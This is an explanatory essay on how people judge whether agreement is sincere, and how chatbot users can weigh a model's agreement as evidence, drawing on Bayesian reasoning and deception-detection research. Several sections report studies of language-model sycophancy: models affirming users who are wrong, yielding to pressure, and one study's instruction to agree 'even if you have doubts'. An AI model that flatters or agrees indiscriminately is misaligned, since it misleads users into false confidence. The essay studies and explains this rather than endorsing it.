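# How people judge whether agreement is sincere, and how chatbot users can do so from text alone

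## When is trust in agreement well calibrated?

Whether a speaker means their agreement is a separate question from whether it is any evidence that the hearer is right. Psychologists who study lying have worked mostly on the first question, and philosophers who study testimony mostly on the second. Chatbots, which use large language models to answer in text, have made both questions practical for anyone who asks one about a plan. Suppose a bakery owner tells a chatbot that she plans to open a second shop and expects it to cover its costs within a year. If the chatbot replies that the plan is sound, how much more confident should she be?

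Replies like that are easy to get. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, quote Google's Gemini 3 Pro calling a proposed paper "a strong, timely, and high-impact research topic". They add that a user who asks whether films are getting longer will probably get an affirming answer, and so will a user who asks whether films are getting shorter. If so, the answer doesn't help either user find out which is true. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a language model's tendency to agree with, validate or praise its user beyond what the facts warrant.

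### Agreement as evidence

The weight of any piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule applies the ratio to the odds:

odds after agreement = odds before × P(agrees if she is right) / P(agrees if she is wrong)

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The baker therefore needs to know both whether a good adviser would have praised the bakery plan and how often the same adviser praises bad plans.

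In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considers a layperson who hears one expert, Y, agree with another, X. If Y is just as likely to follow X's opinion when it is false as when it is true, Goldman calls Y a "non-discriminating reflector" of X, and Y's agreement adds no evidence beyond X's own opinion. This holds whether Y sides with X 80% of the time or 40% of the time, provided the rate does not depend on whether X's opinion is true.

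The baker can put herself in X's place because she has already counted her own opinion once. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's broader principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The objection doesn't affect the narrow case where agreement is equally probable whether the opinion is true or false, since Bayes' rule then gives no update.

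Goldman also describes two ways Y's agreement can carry weight. Y may have reached the view independently, as a separate eyewitness does, or may have listened to X's reasons, looked for what could defeat them, and agreed only after finding nothing. A chatbot that knows the bakery only from its owner's description can't check the facts independently, so its agreement carries weight to the extent that it would have objected to a bad plan.

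### Sincere agreement can be worthless

Agreement is sincere if it matches what the speaker thinks, and feigned if the speaker thinks otherwise. It is informative if it is clearly more likely when the other person is right than when they are wrong, and indiscriminate if it is about equally likely in both cases. People tend to treat sincerity and informativeness as the same thing, but agreement can have one without the other.

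A friend of the baker checks her sums carefully and tells her honestly that they work, but he took the rent from the same out-of-date listing that she did. He would have said the same if the true rent were ruinous. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes independence as deciding for oneself from independence as having a different perspective. The friend decided for himself but lacked a different perspective, so his agreement about the rent only repeats her mistake.

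Now take a flour merchant who wants her business and would praise any plan that sold more bread. He praises this plan, though he privately thinks it will fail. The plan happens to be good, so what he says is true, but she learns nothing from it because he would have said the same of a bad one. Plutarch, in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* (*How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*), wrote that one detects the flatterer "by his being always in agreement". That pattern shows only over many occasions, and the merchant's one remark may not reveal that he is insincere.

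Interests can also bias agreement without anyone lying. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the gap may arise because companies pay to study their more promising drugs. But a reader who knows only the two rates should be less reassured by the lack of an unfavourable conclusion when a drug company sponsored the study.

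Sincerity is an awkward notion to apply to chatbots because people dispute whether a language model thinks anything at all. Judging how informative its agreement is avoids this dispute, since anyone with a set of known answers can count how often the model agrees with true claims and with false ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) takes a similar approach to single replies. When a user believes that 18 − 12 is 6 and the model also gives 6, the reply counts as "genuine agreement", with or without added praise. But one such reply gives the user little evidence, because a model that repeated whatever answer the user gave would also have said 6.

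In an extreme case, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) instructs a "hard-sycophantic" assistant to agree with whatever the user states "even if you have doubts" and never to say that the user is wrong. A model that followed these instructions perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

*BASIL* (2025) argues that a user's stated belief can itself be evidence to the model, so a model that shifts towards the user may be updating rationally. The baker knows her street, so a sensible adviser would give her opinion some weight. But to the extent that the adviser agrees because of her opinion, she should not count that agreement as additional evidence.

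### Two sources, one reply

Suppose the baker is 60% sure of her claim before she asks. A discriminating source agrees 90% of the time when a user is right and 20% when a user is wrong. An indiscriminate source agrees 95% of the time when a user is right and 85% when a user is wrong. Both tell her that the plan is sound.

Among 1,000 users like her, 600 would be right. The discriminating source agrees with 540 of those 600 and with 80 of the 400 who are wrong, so 87% of its agreements (540 of 620) are with users who are right. The indiscriminate source agrees with 570 of the users who are right and 340 of those who are wrong, so only 63% of its agreements (570 of 910) are with users who are right.

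| Source | Agrees if user is right | Agrees if user is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after agreement | Confidence after disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discriminating | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 87% | 16% |
| Indiscriminate | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 63% | 33% |
| Unknown, even chance of each | 92.5% | 52.5% | 1.8 | 73% | 19% |

The discriminating source fits what *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* calls a less-than-fully-reliable source, one that is better than a randomizer but not always right. The indiscriminate source's agreement is almost no evidence, but on the rare occasions when it disagrees, the baker's confidence should drop from 60% to 33%.

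These figures are invented, but both kinds of source exist. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, gave models arithmetic problems with two possible answers, then had a scripted user assert whichever answer the model had not chosen. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 switched to the user's answer 51 percentage points more often when its own answer was wrong (and the user was right). Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 switched about 16 points more often when its own answer was correct, so its agreement was, if anything, slight evidence against the user. The problems all came from one narrow family, so the models may behave differently when discussing bakery plans.

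A model's agreement can also be more informative on one subject than on another. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or a majority favoured one of two answers. They compared how often each model corrected a wrong answer with how often it gave up a right one. Because there were only two options, the ratio of these rates is the likelihood ratio for a user whom the model first contradicted and then agreed with. On factual questions, GPT-4o gave way 20.9% of the time when the pressure pointed to the right answer and 6.4% when it pointed to the wrong one, a ratio of 3.3. On moral questions, the rates were 15.3% and 13.1%, a ratio of 1.2. A user who was still 60% sure of their answer after the model objected should therefore become about 83% sure if it gives way on a factual question, and about 64% sure if it gives way on a moral one.

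Across all nine models, the average ratios were 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morals. The moral figure deserves some caution because, before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral labels about half the time, which is no better than chance. They therefore had too little grasp of those labels to tell good pressure from bad reliably.

Sometimes the rate at which a model affirms people who are wrong is enough to put an upper limit on the ratio. For *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who is in the wrong. They chose only posts where the readers had ruled against the writer. Eleven models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. In one case, reported by the technology news site The Decoder, someone had left their rubbish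 hanging from a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable". If a model affirms 51% of the people who are wrong, its ratio can be only about 2, even if it affirms everyone who is right. Its support would then raise a user's confidence that they are right from 60% to 75% at most. This calculation treats the readers' vote as the truth and the average as if it were one model, but it gives a sense of how weak such support can be as evidence.

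### Trust, reliance and the right amount of each

The usual definitions of trust and reliance come from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on what the agent provides. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it, since a person may trust a system and have no time to use it. If the baker will sign a lease only when she is at least 80% sure, her confidence in the chatbot's verdict is a matter of trust, and signing because of that verdict is reliance.

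Trust is calibrated when it matches what the source can do, and so rises and falls with the source's reliability. Over-trust exceeds the source's capability. Lee and See mention the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Under-trust, which they call "distrust", falls short of the source's capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. The baker over-trusts if praise from an indiscriminate source raises her confidence to 87% and she signs the lease. She under-trusts if her confidence stays at 60% after a discriminating source has agreed, and she may give up a good shop as a result.

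People can trust a chatbot's agreement too much without being vain or lazy. Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that if a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's guess, and the user takes them for a fair sample, even a perfectly rational user grows steadily more confident in the guess without getting closer to the truth. They then had 557 people try to discover a rule behind number triples such as 2-4-6, with a chatbot supplying further triples. The rule was that all three numbers are even. It was found by 29.5% of those who saw random even triples, but only 5.9% of those who worked with GPT-5.1 in its default behaviour. Confidence in the default GPT-5.1 group rose about as much as it did among people whose chatbot was instructed to be sycophantic. In a planned comparison, 8.4% of people shown triples chosen to confirm their guess found the rule, against 14.1% of those shown triples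 chosen to contradict it. This difference was in the expected direction but not statistically significant.

### When the user cannot tell which source has answered

The baker is usually in the situation shown in the bottom row of the table, where she has one reply and does not know what produced it. If she gives each kind of source an even chance, the right figure is about 73%. This is slightly below 75%, the midpoint of 87% and 63%, because indiscriminate sources agree more often, so agreement raises the chance that her source is indiscriminate from 50% to about 59%.

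A user who always moved to 73% confidence would be right on average but would trust one source too much and the other too little. This user's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, which is how finely a person's trust separates more capable systems from less capable ones. A general warning that chatbots flatter people can lower average trust, but it cannot improve resolution.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated an ideally rational user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is while also learning about the world. Over 100 rounds, this user reached 99% confidence in a falsehood much less often than a user who suspected nothing. But when between 10% and 50% of the replies were sycophantic, false certainty was still more common than with an impartial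 chatbot. Above about 60% it became rarer, because so much flattery is easy to spot. The wary user did worse when the chatbot could make only true statements, probably because careful selection of facts is harder to detect than invention. The simulation used simple, made-up evidence. Because it modeled the best possible reasoner, actual users should expect to do no better.

When judging whether another person's agreement is sincere, people look to the face and voice for help. A leakage cue is an unintended sign in the face, voice, body or timing that betrays a concealed thought or feeling. The idea goes back to Ekman and Friesen's *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception* (1969). Such cues bear on sincerity, but most people who try to catch liars do little better than chance, as Ekman wrote in *Why Don't We Catch Liars?* Even a perfect reading of the friend with the out-of-date rent would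 show only that he meant what he said.

The baker needs a diagnostic cue, one whose likelihood ratio differs enough from 1 to change her judgement. If some feature of a reply were three times as common from discriminating sources as from indiscriminate ones, whether or not the user was right, seeing it would raise her estimate from 73% to 79%. A cue that identified the source for certain would move her estimate to 87% if the source was discriminating, or 63% if it was indiscriminate. A chatbot that answers in text has no face or voice to provide such a cue, so she would need some other cue to tell which kind of source she has.

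## How accurately do people detect feigned agreement?

Even if the baker can see the flour merchant's face and hear his voice when he praises her plan, she can probably tell whether he means it only slightly more often than by guessing. The main evidence comes from research on lies in general. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 published and unpublished reports in which 24,483 people tried to tell whether strangers were lying, without training or instruments. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 messages of about 50 seconds, each from a different speaker, and half of the messages were lies. On average the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

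This figure varies little across samples. More than three quarters of them averaged above 50%, but fewer than one in seven averaged above 60%. The best sample reached 73% and the worst 31%, but results varied most in the studies with the fewest judgments, as one would expect if the extremes were mostly luck. Relative to how much judges differ from one another, the ability to tell lies from truths is a larger effect than about 60% of those that social psychologists study. People can therefore detect lies to some extent, but not well enough for any single judgment to be reliable.

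Judges correctly classified 61.3% of truths but only 47.6% of lies, believing the other 52.4%. They were therefore 1.17 times as likely to believe a truth as a lie (61.3/52.4), which is the likelihood ratio for an impression of honesty. If the baker has average ability and thinks the merchant is equally likely to be sincere or feigning, finding him convincing should raise her estimate that he means it from 50% to 54%. Finding him unconvincing should lower it to 45%.

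She learns even less about the plan from her impression of whether the agreement is sincere. In the running example, she was 60% sure of the plan, and agreement from a source of unknown kind raised that to 72.5%. A generous assumption is that discriminating sources always mean their agreement and indiscriminate sources always feign it. The chance that the agreement she heard is sincere would then be about 41%, not 50%, because indiscriminate sources agree more often. If the agreement seemed sincere to her, that chance would rise to 44% and her confidence in the plan to 73.5%. If it seemed insincere, the chance would fall to 36% and her confidence to 71.4%.

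### Truth bias and the share of lies

Judges called about 56% of the messages truthful, although in most studies half were lies. This tendency to judge statements honest more often than they are is called truth bias. Bond and DePaulo suspect that the bias is stronger outside the laboratory, because experiments make people consider whether they are hearing a lie, while in daily life they accept much of what they hear without question. One consequence of truth bias is that people judge truths more accurately than lies, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine calls the veracity effect in *Deception and Deception Detection*.

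It follows that nobody has a single accuracy rate. Hee Sun Park and Levine put the point as a formula:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

The table applies the pooled rates to three groups of people who praise the baker's plan. The middle row is Bond and DePaulo's measurement, and the other two follow from the rates above.

| Share who mean their praise | Overall accuracy | "He means it" is right | "He is feigning" is right |
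| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 60% | 91% | 12% |
| 50% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| 10% | 49% | 12% | 92% |

A baker surrounded by sincere people would be right more often than an equally skilled baker surrounded by flatterers. In the first row, she could reach 90% accuracy by believing everyone. When she does suspect somebody there, she is wrong in about seven cases out of eight. In the bottom row, she is wrong just as often when she judges somebody sincere. Her impression of the speaker changes these error rates by only a percentage point or two from what the share of flatterers alone would predict.

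*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data to see what the usual even split of truths and lies implies for the averages. It draws on Levine's truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest until something makes them doubt it.

Being more suspicious doesn't help much either. Across the studies, judges who correctly identified more lies tended to correctly identify fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53). Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differed mainly in how readily judges called something a lie, and much less in how well they could tell lies from truths. In Lee and See's terms, suspicion lowers trust without improving its resolution.

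### An experiment on feigned agreement

The pooled averages cover many kinds of lies, from small fibs to murderers' denials. *Telling Ingratiating Lies* (DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter, 1985) tested feigned agreement directly. Men and women each discussed four controversial issues with a partner. They sincerely agreed on one issue, sincerely disagreed on another, pretended to agree on a third and pretended to disagree on the fourth. Separate groups of judges then rated the sincerity of each message from a transcript, a sound recording, a silent video or a video with sound.

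The study includes both sincere and feigned agreement, so a judge who distrusts all agreement would rate both low and gain no advantage. If the study included only feigned agreement, the same judge would look perceptive.

Judges detected feigned agreement better than feigned disagreement, particularly when the speaker was addressing an attractive person. The advantage was greatest for judges who could see the speaker, with or without sound. Judges also detected women's lies better than men's, and lies to the opposite sex better than lies to the same sex. Lies to the opposite sex were easiest to detect for judges who had sound, picture or both, rather than words alone. Because judges rated sincerity on a scale, these results show which kinds of lie were easier to detect but not the percentage of correct verdicts, so they can't be compared directly with the 54%.

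Motivation may explain why feigned agreement is the easier kind to spot. DePaulo, Stone and Lassiter discuss their results in these terms, and DePaulo (1992), in *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation*, describes how this might work. Would-be executives may care so much about sounding competent that their voices lose firmness. Someone who badly wants to please may spoil a show of agreement in the same way.

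But people who want to please also agree sincerely, and they can look strained then too. In the 1985 experiment, speakers seemed less sincere to judges when addressing attractive people, even when telling the truth. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that across the whole literature, judges called 57% of messages truthful when the speakers had no special reason to succeed, and 53% when they had one. It is less clear whether motivation also makes lies easier to tell from truths. Experiments that varied motivation directly found a small effect in that direction, but comparisons between studies did not. So if a junior employee looks uneasy while agreeing with the boss, the unease may show only that he cares what the boss thinks of him.

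### Approval without an outright lie

The 1985 speakers lied because the experimenters asked them to, but people who choose their own words have gentler options than lying. DePaulo and Bell (1996), in *Truth and Investment*, had 94 students pick the two paintings they liked most and the two they liked least from a display of 19. The students rated each one and wrote down what they liked and disliked about it before learning that they would discuss the four paintings with an art student. The art student said that one of the liked paintings and one of the disliked ones were special to her, either because she had painted them or because they were among her favourites. The experimenters asked a third of the students to be honest, explaining that artists learn from honest reactions, asked another third to be polite, and gave the rest no special instructions.

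DePaulo and Bell expected people to mislead the artist in ways they could defend if she challenged them. Outright lies were indeed uncommon, even about paintings the speakers had just rated about 2 out of 9. The table shows how often speakers made various comments about the paintings that were special to the artist, and the likelihood ratio of explicit praise calculated from those rates.

| Instruction | Disliked it, but said they liked it | Disliked it and said so | Liked it and said so | Likelihood ratio of "I like it" |
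| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be honest | 3% | 62% | 91% | about 30 |
| None | 16% | 40% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Be polite | 16% | 22% | 81% | 5.1 |

Each row describes only about 31 people, and the 3% is a single person, so the ratios are rough. They also overstate how informative such statements usually are, because the speakers discussed only their favourite paintings and ones they detested. Even so, someone who liked the painting was about five times as likely to say a plain "I like it" as someone who didn't, while the ratio for an observer's impression of honesty is 1.17 in the pooled studies. Not saying "I like it" was also informative. Among speakers given no instructions, 84% of those who disliked the artist's special painting never said they liked it, compared with 21% of those who liked theirs.

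Many of the others avoided giving an overall verdict and talked about details instead. Speakers named on average 5.5 things they liked and 3.3 they disliked about paintings that were special to the artist, compared with 5.0 and 3.9 for the other paintings, although they had liked the two sets equally before the conversation. They leaned towards praise in this way whether or not they liked the special painting. Some of the virtues they named were ones they had not written down beforehand.

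They also flattered by comparison. Among the polite speakers, 47% openly said they disliked a detested painting by somebody else, but only 22% said so when the detested painting was special to the artist. An artist who heard criticism of another painting but not of her own could easily conclude that hers was better, though nobody had said so. The baker's friend could do the same by praising her street and criticizing the café across the road, without saying that her shop will cover its costs.

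Some of this praise may have been sincere, since DePaulo and Bell allow that some speakers may have come to like the special paintings during the conversation. Even then, the artist would have heard a kinder opinion than if the painting had meant nothing to her. Speakers given no instructions rated their own honesty as highly as those asked to be honest, but they told outright lies about the special paintings they detested as often as those asked to be polite.

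### What observers noticed and missed

DePaulo and Bell then showed videotapes of the conversations to 21 students, who knew which paintings were special to the artist but not what the speakers thought of them. These judges noticed that speakers were less honest about the special paintings, especially those the speakers disliked, but underestimated the difference. When speakers disliked a painting, they rated their own honesty 1.28 points lower on a nine-point scale if it was special to the artist, while the judges rated the speakers' honesty only 0.34 points lower.

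The judges did better when asked how much the speaker liked the painting. Speakers had rated the disliked special paintings 2.3 on average and the liked ones 7.4, and the judges guessed 3.8 and 6.0. They overestimated how much speakers liked the disliked paintings by a point and a half. Their honesty ratings hardly differed between conversations about liked and disliked paintings. This suggests that the baker might learn more by asking herself how much the friend seems to like the plan than by asking whether he is lying. Speakers often admitted their dislike or hinted at it, which a listener can notice without detecting any lie.

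Knowing the speaker's situation also helped. In a smaller test within the same study, 65 people read transcripts of some of the conversations. Readers who didn't know that a painting was the artist's own guessed the speaker's liking for it at 5.40 out of 9. Readers who knew guessed 4.66, close to their guess of 4.75 for other people's paintings. Speakers in the full study had liked the two sets equally, so the informed readers, working from text, discounted the praise by about the right amount.

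A second experiment shows how much flattery can pass unnoticed. In *Liking and Lying*, Bell and DePaulo (1996) asked 48 women to discuss paintings politely with an art student. Half had first seen a questionnaire in which the artist shared 17 of their 20 attitudes, and half had seen one in which she disagreed on 17. The first group liked her only about one point more out of nine, but that was enough to change what they said. When a painting they detested was the artist's own, they exaggerated their liking for it by 3.7 points, compared with 2.4 in the other group. Only one of the 24 women who liked her more ever said she disliked any of the artist's own paintings.

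Twelve women who watched the recordings saw no difference between the conversations with liked and disliked artists. They could tell which paintings the speakers preferred, so inattention alone doesn't explain this. But the researchers had cut the artist's remarks about which paintings were hers. Without that information, the judges thought the speakers really liked the artist's own work more than the other paintings (5.4 against 4.7), when the speakers had liked both sets about equally.

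### Confidence and skill

People can't reliably tell from their own confidence whether they have read someone correctly. *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found a correlation of 0.04 between how sure people were and how accurate they were. That is too small to be useful in practice, so if the baker feels certain that the merchant is sincere, she has no more reason to trust her judgment than if she felt hesitant.

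Asking a friend who is supposed to be good at spotting insincerity is unlikely to help much either. Bond and DePaulo's *Individual Differences in Judging Deception* (2008) used the pooled studies to test whether some judges are better than others. A few people in any group score well by luck. After accounting for luck, the standard deviation in judges' ability was less than one percentage point. Judges differed more in how inclined they were to believe people.

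Professional experience does not seem to help. Bond and DePaulo (2006) examined 20 comparisons between ordinary people and those whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, and found that the professionals were no more accurate. Across the wider literature, professionals were slightly more sceptical, judging 52% of messages truthful, compared with 56% for others.

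The larger differences are among speakers. Some people come across as honest and others do not, and according to Levine this has little to do with whether they are telling the truth. He argues that accuracy stays near 54% because a small minority of people lie so badly that they usually give themselves away, while observers can do little more than guess about the rest. In the pooled data, observers disbelieved 38.7% of truths and 47.6% of lies. If they disbelieved ordinary liars as often as they disbelieved people telling the truth, roughly one liar in seven would have to be transparent to account for the difference. If Levine is right, the baker's chance of catching the merchant depends mostly on whether he is a bad liar, and an honest manner should reassure her very little.

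### When the listener is the person being agreed with

Most of these judges watched recordings of strangers and had no stake in being right. Researchers gave judges a special incentive to be accurate in only about one sample in eight. The baker is in the conversation herself, may know the speaker and has a lease to think about. Some of these differences matter less than one might expect.

People in a conversation do not appear to detect lies better than onlookers do. In 11 studies that compared the two directly, listeners and onlookers told lies from truths about equally well. But in the five studies that compared how truthful speakers seemed, listeners judged them more truthful than onlookers did. Across the literature, people judging someone who was speaking to them called 65% of messages truthful, while onlookers to such conversations called 56% truthful. Bond and DePaulo attribute this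 to people's reluctance to imply that the person in front of them is a liar. If the same reluctance affects feigned agreement, people will be more likely to believe it when it is directed at them than when they see it directed at someone else.

Familiarity seems to help a little. Judges who had already seen or heard a speaker reached 55.9% accuracy, compared with 52.3% for judges who had not. They were also more inclined to believe the speaker. None of these judges knew the speaker personally, since Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the two had met beforehand. They mention that research on long-term acquaintances has also found accuracy within a few points of 50%.

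Critics also object that laboratory lies are trivial. This objection has some force for criminal interrogations, though Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have studied high-stakes lies too and still found low accuracy. It has less force for feigned agreement, which is often a small, polite lie that people tell without guilt or preparation. It is stronger when someone has a lot to gain by agreeing, such as a supplier who stands to win a large contract.

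The baker could ask the merchant whether he really means it. Levine reports that this tends to backfire, because observers are more likely to believe a speaker if they have heard someone question him than if he gives the same answer unprompted, and they become no more accurate. Well-chosen questions that draw out checkable information can improve accuracy, but asking for reassurance does not.

The painting studies could not test whether flattered people notice the flattery, because the artists were working for the experimenters and knew which paintings the speakers disliked. Bell and DePaulo suggest that speakers may increase their praise just enough for the artist to notice their goodwill, without looking like flatterers to anyone else. An artist who noticed this goodwill might learn that the speaker liked her but still not know what the speaker thought of the painting.

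The experiments also remove time and knowledge of the speaker's motives, the two things people use most outside the laboratory. Usually, judges had to decide on the spot, and the liars lied because an experimenter had asked them to. Levine notes that in everyday life people mostly discover lies later, through evidence or a confession, and rarely by watching the liar. The baker, for example, may not learn whether the merchant meant his praise until she hears him praise a rival's plan in the same words.

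## Which signs do people read, and how much do they help?

The baker forms an impression of the merchant from his face, his voice and how quickly he answers, long before she hears him praise a rival's plan. That impression can help her only if fake praise looks or sounds different from real praise.

### Why a hidden opinion might show

According to the leakage hypothesis, which Ekman and Friesen proposed in 1969, people who conceal an opinion can give themselves away through slips. They called a slip "leakage" if it reveals the opinion itself, as when the merchant winces at the rent before he smiles, and a "deception clue" if it reveals only that he is hiding something. Leakage would be much more useful to the baker, since she wants to know what he thinks of the plan.

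Ekman and Friesen argued that people learn to control the parts of the body that others watch and comment on. People become good at managing their faces because faces can send many distinct messages quickly and draw a lot of comment. They pay less attention to their hands and least to their legs and feet. A flatterer might therefore smile convincingly while his feet fidget. His face could still show his real expression for a fraction of a second before he hid it.

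Later researchers have mostly attributed such slips to emotion, mental effort and failures of control. The merchant may feel guilty, or fear that she will see through him. He has to hold back "this will fail" while he thinks of something nice to say. If he tries too hard to look natural, he may look stiff.

Honest people have feelings and think hard too, so the hypothesis predicts only that liars will show more of certain signs on average, and researchers have to measure how much more.

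### A pause before "yes"

Timing is a convenient sign to study because an experimenter can change it without changing anything else. *Slow Lies* (Ziano and Wang, 2020) reports 14 experiments with 7,565 people in the United States, Britain and France. In one experiment, 1,133 people listened to short recordings in which a speaker answered "Yes, I did" when asked whether they had liked a friend's cake, or "No, I didn't" when asked whether they had stolen money from their employer. The researchers inserted a silence of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 seconds before the answer, so the words and the voice were identical at every delay.

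One second of silence made no reliable difference to the speaker's sincerity rating. Two seconds lowered it by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and five seconds lowered it by 0.8. Ten seconds lowered it no more than five did.

People find an answer less sincere when it follows a pause, even if they only read about the pause. In a written scenario, a friend asks Maria whether she liked the film they have just seen, and she says she did. Readers rated her sincerity at 5.93 if she answered at once, 5.10 if she waited two seconds and 4.75 if she waited five. Pauses also affect judgments of guilt. When an actor playing a suspect denied a theft, viewers thought the suspect guilty 40% of the time if the denial was immediate and 73% of the time if it came after about five seconds.

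Ziano and Wang suspected that people take a pause as a sign that the speaker is suppressing a true thought or inventing a false one. Observers of slower speakers were more likely to report both suspicions. To check that the suspicions themselves lower sincerity ratings, the researchers then removed timing from the story. Readers rated a woman's sincerity at 4.97 when she said she liked a film, but at 3.31 when the story added that she seemed to be suppressing another thought. In a similar test, adding that she seemed to be improvising lowered her rating from 5.65 to 4.26.

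If this explanation is right, a pause should matter less when there is an innocent reason for it, or when nobody would bother to invent the answer. Two experiments tested this, and the first four rows of the table show their results. The last two rows come from another experiment on a different question. The ratings are average sincerity scores out of seven.

| Answer | Delay | Rating if immediate | Rating if delayed |
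| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best friend says your cake is "really good" | 15 seconds | 6.01 | 4.84 |
| Best friend says your cake is "really bad" | 15 seconds | 6.21 | 5.78 |
| Man denies stealing candy today | 10 seconds | 4.65 | 3.03 |
| Man denies stealing candy ten years ago | 10 seconds | 4.07 | 3.61 |
| Suspect denies theft, no instruction to viewers | 5 seconds | 4.20 | 2.58 |
| Suspect denies theft, viewers told to ignore speed | 5 seconds | 4.16 | 3.18 |

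The pause lowered the perceived sincerity of the compliment almost three times as much as that of the criticism. A friend who wants to be kind has a reason to replace "really bad" with "really good", and the pause gives them time to do it. Few people would use fifteen seconds to replace praise with an insult. Conversational habits may add to the effect. Linguists have found that people tend to delay answers that might offend, so a listener who hears a pause expects bad news and may doubt good news when it comes instead.

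In the candy experiment, the difference was too small to be statistically reliable when the theft had happened ten years earlier. People apparently assumed that the man needed a moment to remember it. They didn't make the same allowance for a murder ten years earlier, which they thought he would remember easily.

The last experiment in the table tested whether people can disregard a pause. Some viewers were told to do so, but only after they had watched the videos and noticed the delay. The instruction cut the effect on sincerity by about 40%. Without it, 75% of verdicts on slow suspects were guilty, compared with 31% for fast ones. With it, the figures were 60% and 35%. Many viewers admitted that they had still taken speed into account. Some may have been unable to undo the impression, and others may have thought the pause was good evidence and seen no reason to ignore it. Ziano and Wang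 could not tell which explanation was right, and suggest giving courts written transcripts when a pause might mislead them.

### Are slow answers less sincere?

The speakers in these experiments were actors or fictional characters, so the ratings measure only how people interpret a pause. Ziano and Wang cite laboratory studies in which people do take longer to lie than to tell the truth, because a liar has to keep both the truth and the lie in mind and hold back the truth. But when researchers combined 32 samples containing 1,330 speakers, the correlation between slower replies and actual lying was −0.02, effectively zero. One possible reason is that some liars have prepared their answers, like a merchant who praises business plans every week.

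A pause can also be a good sign. The baker's friend cannot have checked her sums if he answers the moment she stops talking. Other research that Ziano and Wang discuss has found that people credit slower recommendations with more effort, and think better of hard decisions that took longer. Their own experiments used simple questions, such as whether somebody liked a cake, for which there is little to work out. Whether a bakery will cover its costs is a harder question, and a quick, warm "yes" to it may be perfectly sincere and still worth very little. (A chatbot's delay may reflect nothing more than a busy server.)

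Tone of voice seems more useful for judging compliments. In *The Sound of (In)sincerity*, Fish, Rothermich and Pell (2017) recorded replies to questions such as what the speaker thought of a new hairdo. Some of the compliments were sincere and others hid a low opinion. Thirty listeners could tell them apart to some extent, largely from the voice. Compliments that sounded sincere were faster and began at a higher pitch, while those that sounded insincere tended to get louder as they went on. However, the acoustic analysis used only compliments that had sounded strongly sincere or insincere, so it describes the clearest cases. The pitch finding also differs from research on lies in general, where a higher pitch is slightly more common among liars. The baker could not judge the merchant's sincerity from a high voice without knowing which of these patterns applied.

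### Signs people use and signs that work

In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) compared the two. Using 128 reports covering 4,638 speakers and 18,837 judges, they calculated how strongly each of 66 signs correlated with being judged deceptive. They compared these figures with the correlations with actual lying from *Cues to Deception* (2003), an earlier review by DePaulo and colleagues. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. A positive figure in the table means people who showed more of the sign seemed more deceptive, or were more often lying.

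| Sign | Correlation with seeming deceptive | Correlation with lying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slower reply | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Smiling | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Pleasant face | −0.44 | −0.05 |
| Pleasant voice | −0.31 | −0.04 |
| Looking away | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Sounding uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Higher pitch | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| More detail | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Sounding direct | −0.44 | −0.30 |

People expect a pleasant face and a pleasant voice from somebody who agrees with them, and these signs persuade them far more than they should. The figure for judgments of a pleasant voice is unreliable because it comes from only two groups of speakers. The amount of smiling makes no difference in either column. Ekman and Friesen later argued that a smile of real pleasure also tightens the muscle around the eyes, which a posed smile often doesn't. A count of smiles misses that distinction, so some smiles may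 still be informative.

People are also poor at reporting which signs they use. In a survey of 58 countries, people in 51 of them mentioned averted eyes more often than any other sign of lying. Yet eye contact had a correlation of only 0.15 with seeming truthful, weaker than most of the other signs. Impressions such as incompetence and ambivalence did much more to make a speaker seem deceptive, though people rarely mention them when asked.

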